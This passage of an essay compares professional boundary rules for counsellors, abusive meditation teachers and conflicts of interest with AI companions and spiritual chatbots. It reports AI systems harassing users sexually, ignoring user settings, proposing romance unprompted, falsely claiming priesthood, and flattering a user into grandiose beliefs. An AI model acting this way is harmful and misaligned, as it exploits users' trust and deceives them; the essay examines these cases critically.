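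The Hippocratic Oath forbade doctors to seduce their patients, but modern professional codes were slow to follow. The psychologist Christine Courtois, writing for the International Society for Traumatic Stress Studies (ISTSS), notes that the American Psychological Association added the ban to its ethics code only in 1977. For counsellors, the American Counseling Association's *ACA Code of Ethics* (2014) is still in force, though the association has been revising it. The association published a draft, withdrew it to work through the comments, and promised a final version for autumn 2026. No final version seems to have appeared by early December, so the right-hand column below gives the draft.

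| | 2014 code | 2026 draft |
|---|---|---|
| Current clients | No sexual or romantic relationship with them, their romantic partners or their family members | The same |
| Former clients, their partners and family | None for five years after the last professional contact | The same |
| After five years | The counsellor must put in writing whether the relationship could exploit or harm the former client, and refrain if it could | The counsellor must refrain if it is potentially exploitive or likely to cause harm |
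| Former lovers | The counsellor may not take them on as clients | The same |
| Electronic contact | The ban applies online, and personal virtual relationships with current clients are forbidden | The same |

The draft is slightly looser after the five years. It drops the written assessment and replaces potential for harm with likelihood of harm. A counsellor in love will find it easier to conclude that harm is unlikely than that it is impossible, and without a written record a board would have less to examine afterwards.

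Pope and Vetter did not ask how long after therapy the sex began, so their data do not support five years over any other interval. Britain's General Medical Council sets no fixed period, but it warns doctors that pursuing a former patient is more likely to be an abuse of position if the doctor is a psychiatrist or paediatrician.

### Why a client's consent is not enough

Courtois holds that clients "are not able to give consent", because the therapist has so much more power, status and knowledge. That is a stronger claim than the ban needs, and a harder one to defend, since many clients run companies and raise children. A more modest argument reaches the same rule:

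1. Consent can justify sex only if the person is able to judge what they are agreeing to and is free to refuse.
2. The helper's position, and the idealisation it can produce, seriously weakens that ability or freedom in some clients.
3. Neither the client nor the helper can reliably tell whether this has happened to them.
4. A mistake can do grave and lasting harm, while refusing costs far less.
5. The helper must therefore refuse, even when the client says yes.

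The second premise is based on the accounts of idealisation. The third is too, because a client who expects the relationship to transform them will feel certain about consenting, and the helper, who wants that consent to be valid, is a poor judge of whether it is. Pope and Vetter's survey supports the fourth, whatever the true rate of harm.

Defenders of adult autonomy object that this treats clients like children. Adults may marry their bosses or fall in love in the week after a funeral, and nobody overrides their choices on the grounds that their judgement might be impaired. In the German survey, more than half of those who reported sexual contact as adults said it was consensual, which gives the objection some support. Clemens and colleagues infer that these patients did not understand the special character of the relationship. That reply is close to circular, because it uses the theory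 to dismiss the answers that contradict it. Clemens and colleagues also concede that some patients may have known the professional before treatment began. In Pope and Vetter's survey, 3% of the clients had married the therapist.

A better reply is that the ban restricts the helper and leaves clients free to sleep with anyone else. It can also be justified without showing that most clients suffer. Pope and Vetter compare it to the law against drunk driving, which makes sense even though most drunk drivers get home without hitting anyone. The law applies before anyone knows whether a journey will be safe, and a drunk driver is a poor judge of that.

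A separate argument for the ban does not question the client's judgement. The client came for help, and the helper took on a duty to put that help first. Once sex is a real possibility, the helper has a stake in what the client says and decides, and the client has a reason to hide whatever might put the helper off. One client told Hook and Devereux that effective therapy had ended months before the sex began. Even clear-headed consent would not restore the therapy. The ban continues after therapy ends for the same reason, since otherwise a therapist could end treatment one day and pursue the client the next.

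The autonomy objection still has some force. Hook and Devereux accept that a few such relationships may be loving and equal, and point out that those couples would never come to a clinic for harmed clients. The ban will prevent some good marriages, which is perhaps the best argument for letting it lapse after some years. The second premise is also much weaker for a physiotherapist who treated one sprained ankle than for an analyst who has heard a client's secrets for a decade.

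### Adults who choose a romantic companion

An AI companion sold as a boyfriend has no other role for romance to compromise, so the argument from the helper's duty does not apply when an adult chooses it for romance. The concern about the user's judgement remains. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) applies attachment theory, which describes how people seek safety in those they depend on. It predicts that AI companions will draw unusually strong attachment, partly because users also want to look after them.

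Early interviews fit the prediction closely. For *The Arc of Artificial Romance*, Chen and Hiniker (2026) interviewed 16 people who had had a romance with an AI system between the ages of 18 and 25. Participants said the relationship felt like a drug they could not quit and left them less interested in romance with people. Four of the 16 spoke as if the companion might one day leave the digital world, perhaps to meet them in the afterlife. Hook and Devereux's clients had also made the comparison with drugs and hoped for transcendence.

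The same complaint about human partners appears in *The AI Amplifier Effect* (2026), where the AI partner sets a standard "that no human partner can sustainably meet". One participant thought that dating a person at the same time would be disrespectful to the AI. But idealisation can wear off. In *Fast-Food Intimacy* (2026), Chinese women who used an AI boyfriend on the app Soul found that it forgot who they were, and some lowered their expectations or came to treat it as a practical support. As AI memory improves, users will probably lose this reason to stop idealising their companions.

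None of this is enough to justify a ban. Chen and Hiniker's participants also reported better well-being, fewer symptoms of mental disorders and new social skills, and some became more willing to wait for a partner who would treat them well. A sample of sixteen volunteers, recruited largely through online communities, is not enough to show whether the gains outweigh the losses. The fourth premise also changes, because a therapist who refuses sex can still give clients what they came for, whereas refusing these users romance would deny them what they came for. Adults should therefore be free to choose, but their choice does not entitle a provider to exploit the attachment afterwards or ignore signs of emotional overreliance.

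A romantic companion that also serves as a therapist is a harder case. *My Boyfriend is AI* (2025) analysed a Reddit community in which users credited their AI partners with psychological healing and likened them to professional mental health care. The ban forbids human helpers from combining these roles, but with AI the user has often combined them deliberately. A provider can hardly stop people from telling an AI partner their troubles, but it can refrain from advertising a romantic product as treatment.

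### A mentor that turns flirtatious

*Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (2026) describes a young woman who had an AI system write an essay on a topic they had been discussing. The system ended the essay with an acknowledgement thanking "my human partner". When she questioned this, it asked whether she would be willing to be its partner, and she agreed at once. A counsellor who did this would face a disciplinary hearing, and the client's consent would not be a defence.

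Most of this reasoning also applies to an AI mentor. The user came for something other than romance, has perhaps confided a good deal, and may want to stay on good terms with a system they rely on. Refusing deprives the user of little, since anyone who wants an AI romance can get one openly elsewhere. Software has no sexual desires, but its provider may earn more from users who feel wanted. An AI mentor should therefore neither start a flirtation nor return one. If the user starts one, the mentor can follow Hook and Devereux's advice to therapists and say plainly that there can be no personal relationship, without rejecting the person, then carry on with the work.

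A five-year wait between mentoring and companionship makes little sense for a product that can change persona in seconds. But part of the reason for the wait still applies, because a companion given the notes from a year of mentoring would start with a record of what the user was ashamed of. A provider that offers both could start the companion without those notes unless the user asks to transfer them.

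Unwanted sexual advances are wrong in any role. For *AI-induced Sexual Harassment*, Namvarpour, Pauwels and Razi (2025) started with 35,105 negative reviews of the companion app Replika, posted between 2017 and 2023. They used a language model to pick out likely complaints of sexual harassment, checked them by hand and kept 800. In 177 of these, the chatbot persisted with behaviour the user found inappropriate, and in 106 it sent unwanted photos or made unwanted requests for them. Another 85 described failed safeguards, such as a chatbot that ignored the relationship setting or an instruction to stop. Many of the users had wanted a friend or something like a therapist.

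The 800 complaints do not show how common the problem was, because most users never write a review and the newest complaints are three years old. They do help to assign responsibility, because a user who has set the relationship to "friend" has refused as clearly as the product allows, and only the provider can make the setting work. In 93 of the reviews, users complained that the seduction looked like marketing.

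### Users under 18

The ban on sex with clients who are minors can be justified without a theory of idealisation. Counsellors do not treat a minor's agreement as sufficient even for ordinary counselling. Under the American Counseling Association's code, they seek the minor's assent and weigh it against the parents' rights and responsibilities. Clemens and colleagues counted all sexual contact before 18 as involuntary.

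The rule also shouldn't depend on proof of harm in each case. Three psychologists in Pope and Vetter's survey each described one client who had sex with a therapist while still a minor, and each judged that it had done no harm. Few people would conclude that this entitled the therapist to do it. The psychologists are at least as likely to have missed some harm as to have been right, since the effects can take years to appear.

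In a 2025 survey by the Center for Democracy and Technology, which Chen and Hiniker cite, about one in five American high school students said that they or someone they knew had had a romantic relationship with an AI. This figure overstates how many students have had such a relationship, because several respondents may have been thinking of the same person. Replika's reviewers also complained of sexual behaviour towards minors. An AI companion or mentor should not engage in romance or sexual role-play with a user under 18, whoever starts it. The provider has to take most of the responsibility for preventing this, because a model often cannot tell from a chat whether a user is 16 or 19.

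Providers could easily apply this too broadly. A 15-year-old may ask an AI mentor how contraception works, or what to do about a boyfriend who keeps pressing her for pictures. A chatbot that refused to continue at the first mention of sex could leave her with nobody to ask.

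## What abuse by meditation teachers showed about unchecked authority

Unlike the client of a licensed therapist, a meditation student often has nobody to complain to except the teacher's followers. Outsiders have examined abuse by teachers in three meditation communities: Rigpa, Shambhala and Rinzai-ji.

### Sogyal Rinpoche and Rigpa

Sogyal Lakar, known as Sogyal Rinpoche (an honorific for Tibetan teachers), wrote *The Tibetan Book of Living and Dying* and led Rigpa, an international network of Buddhist centres. In July 2017 eight former students wrote a letter accusing him of beating and sexually exploiting the people around him. Rigpa's British and American charities hired a law firm, whose lead investigator took evidence from 22 witnesses. Baxter (2018), in *Outcome of an Investigation into Allegations Made Against Sogyal Lakar*, upheld the main accusations on the balance of probabilities,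 the standard of proof in an English civil court.

Thirteen of the 22 said he had hit them. One attendant reported more than 200 beatings between 2006 and 2010. He usually used a wooden backscratcher, and witnesses said the beatings often followed quarrels with his girlfriends. Baxter accepted that he might have intended some blows as teaching but found that he had also used several attendants as a punching bag. She concluded that he had coerced young women into sexual acts and had offered an attendant to another lama for sex. She did not uphold the allegation of sex with girls under 16 because there was not enough proof. Nobody gave evidence for a claim that he made students photograph their genitals for him.

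Sogyal, who had cancer, gave no interview. He wrote that he had never knowingly set out to harm anyone and asked those who felt hurt to forgive him, but he neither admitted nor denied particular acts. Three senior managers described taps and soft punches, as did a woman he had punched in the stomach in front of several hundred people in August 2016. She said she had cried afterwards for an unrelated reason. Baxter thought her wording was so close to the managers' that it sounded like a party line, though she may have meant what she said. But other attendants told Baxter about bleeding wounds, a concussion that lasted for days and a student knocked unconscious.

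### Sakyong Mipham and Shambhala

Sakyong Mipham inherited the leadership of Shambhala, another large Buddhist network, from his father, Chögyam Trungpa. In 2018 a group called Buddhist Project Sunshine published accounts of sexual abuse by him and others. Shambhala hired a law firm to investigate and released the results (Shambhala, 2019). A hundred people had contacted the investigator, Selina Bath. Forty-two of them reported possible sexual misconduct, and ten of those reports were about Sakyong Mipham. Bath could investigate a complaint only if the person making it agreed to be identified to the accused, and she completed just three investigations.

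One woman described a 2011 birthday party where the Sakyong, who was drunk, pulled up her dress, groped her and kissed her. She froze and wondered whether it was "a test of some kind". None of the men in the room stepped in. The Sakyong admitted the kiss, and Bath found that he had committed sexual misconduct.

Bath also found it more likely than not that the Sakyong had made sexual advances to a second woman and had suggested that she donate her townhouse. She did not find that he had sexually assaulted this woman, and she did not uphold the woman's allegations that he had tried to force her to have sex with other men and had had sex with teenagers at a retreat centre. In a sworn statement, he denied the most serious allegations and any sexual relationship with her, but did not address the townhouse. Bath did not substantiate the third complaint, which concerned another member. The Sakyong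 stopped teaching in February 2019, but Global News reported that he remained available to students who wanted to keep in touch with him.

### Joshu Sasaki and Rinzai-ji

Joshu Sasaki moved from Japan to Los Angeles in 1962 and taught Zen there until he was about 105. In November 2012 a former monk publicly accused him of decades of groping and sexual coercion. Three teachers from other Zen groups then gathered accounts from 25 people who had studied with him. The teachers concluded that he had groped and harassed women students for decades (Oppenheimer and Lovett, 2013, *Zen Groups Distressed by Accusations Against Teacher*). Much of this happened in the private interviews where a Zen teacher tests a student on a koan, a paradoxical story or question.

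*For Whose Best Interest* (Lachs, 2015) reports the council's estimate that he had made advances to as many as 300 women. That number is a guess, but the abuse is hardly in dispute. Rinzai-ji's board at first said the allegations were new to it. In January 2013, Rinzai-ji's senior priests wrote, "Sadly, we cannot deny these accusations", in an open letter that Lion's Roar, a Buddhist magazine, republished. They admitted that they had known of the problem for decades and had failed to stop it.

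### How doubt became the student's failing

Students in all three communities had learned to distrust their own objections. Sogyal taught Vajrayana, the tantric form of Buddhism found mainly in Tibet and the Himalayas. In Vajrayana, a bond called samaya joins student and teacher. Sogyal's students understood that samaya forbade them to criticise him, and that breaking it would harm their families' health and send them to the worst of eighteen hells. In a recorded talk that Baxter heard, he told students, "Don't resist; trust. If you resist, you're very stupid."

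Sasaki used a Zen teaching in much the same way. In a poem she sent him in 1988, a woman recalled that when she asked why he kept touching her, he answered "nonattachment". One of his monks told another woman that sexualising was a way of teaching particular women. Lachs writes that senior priests treated any objection to Sasaki's conduct as a sign that the student did not understand Zen.

Under such a doctrine, nothing the teacher does can count against him. His students see compassion in his kindness and a rarer kind of compassion when he hits someone, and they take any objection as a sign of how much ego the objector has left to remove. One of Sogyal's former instructors described feeling disgust when he humiliated people in public and meditating on it as a passing thought to let go, a practice that taught her to ignore a feeling that might have warned her.

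Students also took a teacher's attainment as proof of good character. Lachs explains this with the sociologist Pierre Bourdieu's model of religious authority, which has three parts: a perfect source of truth in the past, a channel that carries it forward, and a living spokesman. In Zen these are the Buddha, an unbroken line of masters who each authorise the next, and the student's own master. Sasaki had this authorisation. According to Lachs, he had also faced prosecution in Japan over temple money, and nobody told his American students.

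An older, slower way of recognizing teachers might have caught this. In *Ethics in the Teacher-Student Relationship*, notes from a 1993 meeting with Western teachers, the Dalai Lama recalls that nobody used to appoint teachers. A good practitioner taught the few people who asked, and gained a reputation as those students developed good qualities. Sasaki's students in Los Angeles had to rely instead on his title and manner.

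Many students had good reason to be grateful. Lesage's email in *Sexual Allegations about Joshu Roshi* (2012) describes the harm Sasaki did but also credits him with transforming Lesage's life. Baxter heard from people who had benefited greatly from Sogyal, and she noticed that students outside his inner circle had very different experiences from those within it. Thousands of satisfied students could therefore be telling the truth without knowing about the beatings.

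### Why complaints went nowhere

A student who complained could lose food, housing and community at once. Sogyal's attendants typically worked for food and a bed, and some slept about three hours a night for weeks. One woman was 20 when he offered her to another lama. She locked herself in a bathroom and realised that she had no money and nowhere else to live. Tricycle, another Buddhist magazine, reported that after a woman confronted Sasaki in the 1980s, hardly anyone in the community she had belonged to for 20 years would associate with her.

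A teacher's authority could extend even to students' confidential therapy. Some of Sogyal's attendants saw a therapist who was also his student. They said the therapist traced their distress to their parents. In a recorded public teaching, Sogyal asked this therapist to share something from an attendant's sessions, and the therapist did.

The leaders of these groups often knew a good deal about the abuse. In February 1994 a Rigpa trustee told senior students that Sogyal was misusing money, sex and power, and one of them made the trustee withdraw his statement from the minutes. Women had confided in a former trustee, who in July read the senior students an 18-page account of what they had said. The first trustee remembered one senior student asking whether any of it was "out there anywhere". In November an American woman sued Sogyal and Rigpa for sexual and physical abuse, and the case was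 eventually settled. When the Charity Commission, the regulator in England and Wales, asked about the lawsuit, a senior student replied that preliminary findings showed "there is nothing in it", according to the trustee's notes.

The Charity Commission's *Charity Inquiry* (2020) concedes that in 1994 the regulator apparently accepted the majority's assurances and did nothing more, though it has since destroyed its records. Rigpa drafted a grievance procedure but never adopted it. In 2007 another trustee resigned over a woman's account of abuse, and learned only later of earlier complaints. The Commission eventually barred two former trustees from running charities, one for eight years and one permanently.

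Residents of Rinzai-ji's mountain centre wrote to Sasaki in December 1997 about the women he had hurt. He threatened to resign, Lesage recalls, and at the end of a retreat a senior priest told everyone, "If you don't like what's going on here, leave!" Some monks decided to warn each new woman that Sasaki might grope her. The warnings were decent in the circumstances, but they left the women to protect themselves.

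Three scandals can't show how often powerful teachers abuse students. Investigators looked at these communities because someone had already complained, and nobody has counted the communities where equally powerful teachers behaved well. Research is at an early stage. Gleig, Jacoby and Langenberg (2026), in *Editors' Introduction*, describe a symposium in October 2024 as the first academic conference on Buddhism and sexual abuse. Outside oversight doesn't always prevent abuse either, since licensed therapists have also had sex with clients. The cases are better evidence of how long abuse can continue. Rigpa's leaders received a detailed warning 23 years before the letter that ended Sogyal's career.

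### Codes, investigators and boards

Some Buddhist groups had written rules long before these scandals became public. In *A Path with Heart* (1993), Jack Kornfield printed a code for teachers at Spirit Rock and the Insight Meditation Society, two American centres he had helped to found. It follows the five Buddhist precepts, on killing, stealing, sexual misconduct, false speech and intoxicants. Teachers agree not to exploit their authority for sex, and the code says that "a sexual relationship is never appropriate between teachers and students". A teacher must wait at least three months after the last formal teaching before starting a relationship with a former student, while counsellors must wait five years with former clients. The shorter wait suggests that the centres saw the bond between teacher and student as weaker than that between counsellor and client, or simply that several of their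 teachers had married former students.

A centre can also withdraw its endorsement. Abrahams (2019) reported in *Two Embattled Buddhist Leaders Pressured to Stop Teaching* that Spirit Rock revoked Noah Levine's teaching authority in February 2019 after an investigation of sexual misconduct. But Levine needed no licence to teach, so Spirit Rock could not stop him from teaching elsewhere.

The wording of a code also matters. Rigpa published a code in June 2018 and set up a grievance council of senior Western Buddhist teachers (Rigpa, 2018). Under the code, students were allowed to say no to a guru, but this relies on the student to refuse someone she has learned never to doubt. The Charity Commission similarly criticised Rigpa's international policies for blurring consent with submission and making students too responsible for their own safety.

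Outside investigators did much better than the communities had done on their own, but they depended on the communities for money and access. Some of the eight people who signed the letter about Sogyal suspected that the investigation was a trap. Baxter spent months agreeing terms with them, including a promise that Rigpa would not sue witnesses, and some never replied. More people came forward than the scope of her investigation allowed her to interview. Rinzai-ji hired An Olive Branch, a Zen Buddhist nonprofit, to receive reports of harm in confidence, but Rinzai-ji's *Important Announcement* explains that reports needing resolution would go to a council of Rinzai-ji's own members.

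Baxter's most useful recommendations were about who holds power. She wanted some trustees and managers to come from outside the student body, and she wanted nobody in management to feel bound to show the guru "unwavering respect". She also called for an outside helpline, a fund for counselling, and either a ban on sex between teachers and students or strict safeguards around it.

The Greater Boston Zen Center reached similar conclusions after it suspended its spiritual director for sexual misconduct in December 2020. Under American law, a nonprofit's board governs it, even if a revered teacher founded it. The centre warns against "puppet boards" that approve whatever the founder wants, and it wants ordinary members as well as teachers to be trained in how a nonprofit works. It also changed its bylaws so that senior teachers cannot stand for election to the board. The bylaw probably matters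 more than the training, because Rigpa's trustees had legal duties all along, but most of them were still Sogyal's students.

### A disputed ethics training

The Greater Boston Zen Center had already hired an ethics trainer in 2019 from Right Use of Power, a programme that teaches people to recognise different kinds of power and use them well. In *Our Concerns with Right Use of Power*, the centre objects most strongly to the workshop's formula that the person with more power is "150% responsible" for good relations and the person with less is "100% responsible". It argues that this blames the victim in a case of sexual misconduct. It also complains that the workshop left out basic warning signs, such as private meetings, special attention and demands for secrecy, all of which featured in its own case.

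The formula may do little harm in a quarrel between a manager and an employee, where both have usually done something to regret, but it fits badly when only one person had the duty to refuse. According to the centre, the trainer wrote to two of its officers in 2021 that the student had also misused her power and should apologise to the teacher's wife.

By then the centre had hired the programme's founder and a colleague to help it respond to the misconduct. Within weeks, they reportedly arranged meetings between the student and the teacher, without a supporter for her. They told her to keep the meetings confidential, as the teacher had told her to keep quiet during the abuse. They preferred the phrase "secret romantic relationship" to "abuse". They also planned a circle in which people would thank the teacher for his teaching, and the student had to ask to be left out.

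This is one side of a bitter dispute. The centre says it tried to discuss its concerns with the trainer and consultants and found them unreceptive. Its essay, last revised in November 2023, includes no reply from them. The centre also overstates the law when it suggests that such relationships are automatically illegal, since only a minority of American states criminalise sex between clergy and the people they counsel. But its objection to the early meetings is persuasive even without the legal point, because a student who has spent a year deferring to a teacher is in a poor position to negotiate with him a few weeks later.

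### The case for strong authority, and its limits

Defenders of Vajrayana have a serious argument for giving a teacher unusual power. They say people are bad at seeing their own vanity and self-deception, so a student who accepts only the corrections she already agrees with will keep the faults she cannot see. She therefore chooses a teacher carefully and permits the teacher to unsettle her. A senior Rigpa student told Baxter that Sogyal used to give him pointless jobs, until he realised how much of his work had served his own self-regard. Another teacher, Dzogchen Ponlop, compares the method to a controlled burn that keeps a forest healthy.

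In an August 2017 essay on the Rigpa scandal, Dzongsar Khyentse, a prominent Bhutanese lama, wrote that a student who has knowingly entered the Vajrayana path breaks samaya by criticising the teacher, even in private. He added that the teacher must first test and prepare the student, and explain what the path involves.

Rigpa did not meet that condition. Many witnesses told Baxter that they had received no meaningful initiation, or had not understood it. One said that students arrived at a retreat and learned "bit by bit" what they had committed themselves to. Even informed permission would not be enough if the student could never withdraw it. Athletes can leave a coach and tell a newspaper why, which weakens Sogyal's comparison of his methods to training in sport.

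Mingyur Rinpoche (2017), in *When a Buddhist Teacher Crosses the Line*, sets limits from within the same tradition. He accepts that students owe their teachers respect, but holds that physical, sexual and psychological abuse are not teaching methods, and that a student who exposes serious or persistent abuse does not break samaya. Under these limits, teachers can still be demanding but lose their immunity. His reading also removes the threat that had silenced many of Baxter's witnesses, at least for students who accept it over their own teacher's.

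### When the spiritual guide is an AI system

Many people already ask general-purpose assistants about their beliefs, and some products are made specifically for spiritual use. The app Text With Jesus answers as Jesus or one of the apostles, and several Indian chatbots answer as the god Krishna, drawing on the Bhagavad Gita.

These products borrow authority in roughly the way Bourdieu described, with a persona acting as the spokesman for scripture. The weak point is the language model that generates the persona's words. In 2023 the news site Rest of World found that some of the Krishna chatbots condoned killing in the name of duty. A user who believes that an answer comes from scripture may give it more weight than the same answer from an ordinary assistant.

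A persona can also claim a rank that nobody gave it. In April 2024 Catholic Answers, an American organisation that explains and defends Catholic teaching, launched a chatbot called Father Justin. It told users it was a real priest, heard confessions and offered absolution. After complaints, the organisation removed the chatbot's collar and title within days. Rinzai-ji took half a century to deal with its teacher, but a provider can correct a persona's false claim almost at once, so it has little excuse for leaving one in place.

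The doctrine of doubt is more likely to return in a changed form. A chatbot trained on approval is less likely to tell users that their objections show too much ego than to tell them that they are right, or even chosen. In May 2025 *Rolling Stone* reported the case of a woman whose partner had begun treating ChatGPT as a spiritual guide. The chatbot called him a "spiral starchild", and he came to believe that he was God. He told her that he was growing so fast that he might have to leave her if she didn't use it too. Unlike Sogyal's students, who had to suppress their own doubts, he only had to dismiss his partner's. One partner's account cannot show whether the chatbot caused his beliefs or encouraged ones he already had, but either would be harmful.

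People could also deliberately recreate the older form of unchecked authority with AI. Some living teachers, including the author Deepak Chopra, now offer AI versions of themselves. If a teacher like Sogyal supplied the recordings for one, it might well tell students to trust and not resist, at any hour and with nobody else present.

Complaints can fail inside a company much as they failed inside Rigpa. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made ChatGPT markedly more flattering, then withdrew it within days. The company later explained that a few of its expert testers had felt the model seemed slightly off, but that it had released the update anyway because the many users who tried it seemed to like it. OpenAI was open about the mistake and corrected it, which is far more than Rigpa's leaders did.

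Other parts of the pattern cannot recur with software alone. A chatbot cannot hit anyone or get into their bed. Users do not live or work in a community it runs, so they can usually leave without losing their home and friends, unless a human group has formed around it. A chatbot can still ask for secrecy, but the conversation may leave a full written record. Baxter had to reconstruct much of what happened from memories up to 25 years old. An investigator with the user's permission could read exactly what an AI guide had said, if the company had kept the record and was willing to share it.

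## Conflicting roles and the helper's own interests

The therapist who treated Sogyal's attendants was also Sogyal's student, and served him at the clients' expense. A dual relationship is a second relationship with a client, such as friend, lover, employer or seller, alongside the helping one. A conflict of interest arises when a helper has another interest that is likely to bias their judgement or expose the client to exploitation, even if no one has done anything wrong. The two often occur together, but a therapist who sings in the same choir as a client has a second role with little at stake. A therapist who owns shares in the clinic to which she refers clients has a conflict of interest even if she has no other relationship with them.

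### Friendship, business, referrals, gifts and self-disclosure

Psychologists in the United States work under the ethics code of the American Psychological Association (APA), whose current version took effect in January 2017. The code uses the term "multiple relationship" for a second relationship with a client alongside the professional one. The term also covers a relationship with someone close to the client, such as the client's husband, and even the promise of a later relationship. A therapist who tells a client that they can be friends once therapy is over has already entered one. Psychologists must avoid a second relationship if they could reasonably expect it to impair their work or to risk exploiting or harming the client. The code permits other second relationships.

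Friendships and most business dealings fall under that general test. Barter has a separate rule, which allows psychologists to accept goods or services instead of a fee only if this does not interfere with treatment or exploit the client. The melons that Kroll defended would probably meet that standard, but the 5,000 chicks would not.

The codes differ most on referrals. When psychologists share fees with another professional, each must be paid for services provided, not for the referral. The American Counseling Association's 2014 code likewise forbids counsellors to take commissions for referring clients. Coaches may take them if they tell the client. According to ICF's *Insights and Considerations for Ethics (ICE)* (2025), coaches must also disclose discounts, free services and commissions they give to charity, but they need not reveal the amount.

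Counsellors who are offered a gift are supposed to consider its value, the client's reasons for giving it and their own reasons for wanting to accept it. The APA and ICF codes have no separate rules on gifts or self-disclosure, so both fall under the general duties to avoid harm and exploitation. A coach who briefly mentions a promotion she didn't get may encourage a client who has just missed out on one. But if she spends half the session talking about her divorce, the client ends up supporting her.

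Coaching rules assume that many coaches have more than one profession. A doctor who offers health coaching may give medical advice, but under the ICF guidance she should first say that she is changing roles, get the client's agreement, and explain which rules now apply and where to complain. Some combinations are too risky even with these steps, so the guidance advises coaches not to help investigate misconduct at a workplace while they are coaching its employees.

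### When the employer pays and the employee is the client

Companies often pay for their employees' coaching. The ICF calls the company the sponsor and the employee the client. Suppose a firm hires a coach to help a manager run her team better, and in the third session she says that she is applying for jobs elsewhere. The firm would like to know this, and the coach has a reason to tell it because he would like to be hired again.

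The ICF's solution is for all parties to agree before coaching begins on what information the coach will pass on, to whom and how. If the firm wants progress reports, many coaches write them with the client, who then decides whether anyone else sees them. Psychologists have a similar duty to explain at the outset who the client is, who will have access to information and how it will probably be used.

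Such an agreement protects the manager's secret only if it covers the case. If it doesn't, under the guidance the coach should look for a resolution in "the best interests of all parties", which may not exist here. Coaches also have no legal privilege, so a court can order them to reveal what a client said.

When an employer buys an AI coach for its staff, the provider is in the same position as a human coach hired by the employer. Employees confide in the AI, but the employer decides whether to renew the contract. An employee who is told only that "your organisation may access usage data" would not know whether her manager can read what she wrote about him.

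### What therapists told Borys and Pope

*Dual Relationships between Therapist & Client*, the source of the earlier figures on gifts, was the first national study to focus on nonsexual dual relationships. Borys and Pope sent surveys to 4,800 American clinicians, 800 men and 800 women from each of the national associations of psychologists, psychiatrists and social workers. They randomly assigned each clinician either to rate how ethical the acts were or to report on their own practice, so nobody could adjust their report to match ratings they had just given. About 49% of the clinicians replied.

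| Act | Called it never ethical | Had done it with at least a few clients |
|---|---|---|
| Selling a product to a client | 71% | 2% |
| Inviting a client to a personal party | 64% | 7% |
| Treating one's own employee | 58% | 12% |
| Employing a client | 50% | 8% |
| Buying goods or services from a client | 37% | 22% |
| Telling a client about one's current personal stresses | 26% | 39% |
| Accepting goods or services as payment | 21% | 17% |
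| Becoming friends after therapy ends | 15% | 30% |
| Treating a client's relative, friend or lover | 13% | 61% |

Therapists were strictest about selling to clients and much less strict about treating a client's family and friends, although that can leave a therapist hearing both sides of a quarrel. Male therapists reported slightly more social involvement and slightly more dual professional roles with clients than female therapists did.

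The right-hand column probably makes therapists look more restrained than they were. The form combined "no clients" with "no opportunity", so the 97% who had never sold a client anything include therapists with nothing to sell. The ratings are biased toward strictness for a different reason. About 58% of respondents described their approach as mainly psychodynamic, the tradition that grew out of psychoanalysis, and this group took the strictest view of social and financial involvement. A survey today might find more tolerance. Borys and Pope warned against treating common practice as an ethical standard, and they did not ask whether any client came to harm.

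### Small communities

The only therapist in a town will eventually treat her dentist or her son's teacher. If she refused, they would be left without help. This is one reason the APA's test is based on the risk of harm rather than on whether a second role exists.

Alotaibi and Alotaibi (2026), in *Professional Boundaries and Ethical Obligations in Saudi Arabia*, describe a similar problem in communities where clinicians meet clients through family, work and local events. They propose that clinicians distinguish second roles they can avoid from those they can only manage with precautions, and decline treatment where exploitation or biased judgement is predictable. Their proposal draws on law, religious ethics and earlier literature, but nobody has yet shown that it leads to better decisions.

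In Borys and Pope's survey, clinicians who lived and worked in the same small town were more tolerant of social and financial involvement with clients. They scored 14.2 on a scale from 0 to about 33, compared with about 12.2 for clinicians elsewhere. They also reported more financial dealings with clients, but no significant difference in social involvement. This seems to reflect necessity more than lax standards, since a therapist in a small town may have few other places to shop. That necessity justifies buying bread at a client's bakery for the usual price, but it would not justify asking the baker for a loan.

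### The fiduciary argument

A fiduciary duty is a duty to use entrusted power only in the interest of the person who entrusted it. The case for placing helpers under such a duty has five steps:

1. The client entrusts the helper with power, such as influence over whether to leave a job or a marriage, in order to get help.
2. The helper acquires private knowledge that would make the client easy to exploit.
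3. The client cannot check the helper's motives. When a therapist recommends six more months, the client cannot see whether the reason is her depression or his mortgage.
4. Ordinary bargaining therefore does not protect the client, because it works only when buyers can judge what they are getting.
5. So the helper must use this power only in the client's interest, avoid conflicts where possible and disclose the rest.

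Alotaibi and Alotaibi support the first two premises by pointing to the therapist's specialised knowledge and institutional power, and to clients who often arrive in distress. The extent to which the third is true depends on the kind of help. Someone who hires a coach to improve her job applications will soon know whether she is getting more interviews, but a client in long therapy may have no similar way to judge the results.

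Critics of the fourth premise can argue that disclosure restores fair bargaining. If the coach admits to the commission, an adult can decide how far to trust the recommendation. This is roughly the ICF's position, and it is reasonable for a client choosing between two personality tests. But a client who knows about the commission still has to guess how much it affected the advice, and a client who idealises the helper is unlikely to discount the advice at all. The original argument is also clearer than the ICF's position about the manager who is looking for another job. It implies that her interest comes first, whoever pays.

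### Whose interest conflicts with the user's

Much of this applies to AI. Users confide in these systems but cannot see the provider's hidden instructions or how it trained the model. But AI is easier to check than a therapist in one way, because a tester can ask a model for advice a thousand times, with and without a sponsor's product in its instructions, and compare the answers. These tests help auditors more than they help individual users.

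It is harder to say whose interests the user needs protection from. The model may have no interests, but it can still have tendencies that work against the user. If it was trained to prolong conversations, it will tend to prolong them whether or not it wants anything. When a companion called Anna talks of longing for a trip to Paris, that wish is part of the character. The provider, however, has revenue to gain and, unlike Anna, can be sued. A fiduciary duty would therefore have to fall mainly on the provider, even though the user would notice a breach in what the model wrote.

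A chatbot's bad conduct does not always reveal a commercial motive. In 2023 an early version of Microsoft's Bing chatbot told the reporter Kevin Roose that he was not happily married and was in love with the chatbot. Microsoft had no obvious gain from this. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (Knox, Bradford and colleagues, 2025) uses the exchange to illustrate a needy, jealous style of attachment. It suggests possible causes, including training text full of jealous lovers, training goals that reward engagement, and efforts to make characters believable. The paper analyses four harmful traits in detail and fourteen more briefly, and proposes causes and effects for researchers to test. Because it draws on both real incidents and science fiction, it is more useful as a list of traits to look for than as proof that any of them is common.

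Some people who work for a provider may have professional duties. APA's *Ethical Principles of Psychologists and Code of Conduct* (2024), a draft revision, explicitly covers psychologists' work on artificial intelligence and mental health technology. It was still a draft in August 2026, when APA's *Ethics Committee Presents* advertised a discussion of it. A code like this can bind a psychologist who helps design a companion, but not the company that employs her.

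### How providers earn money

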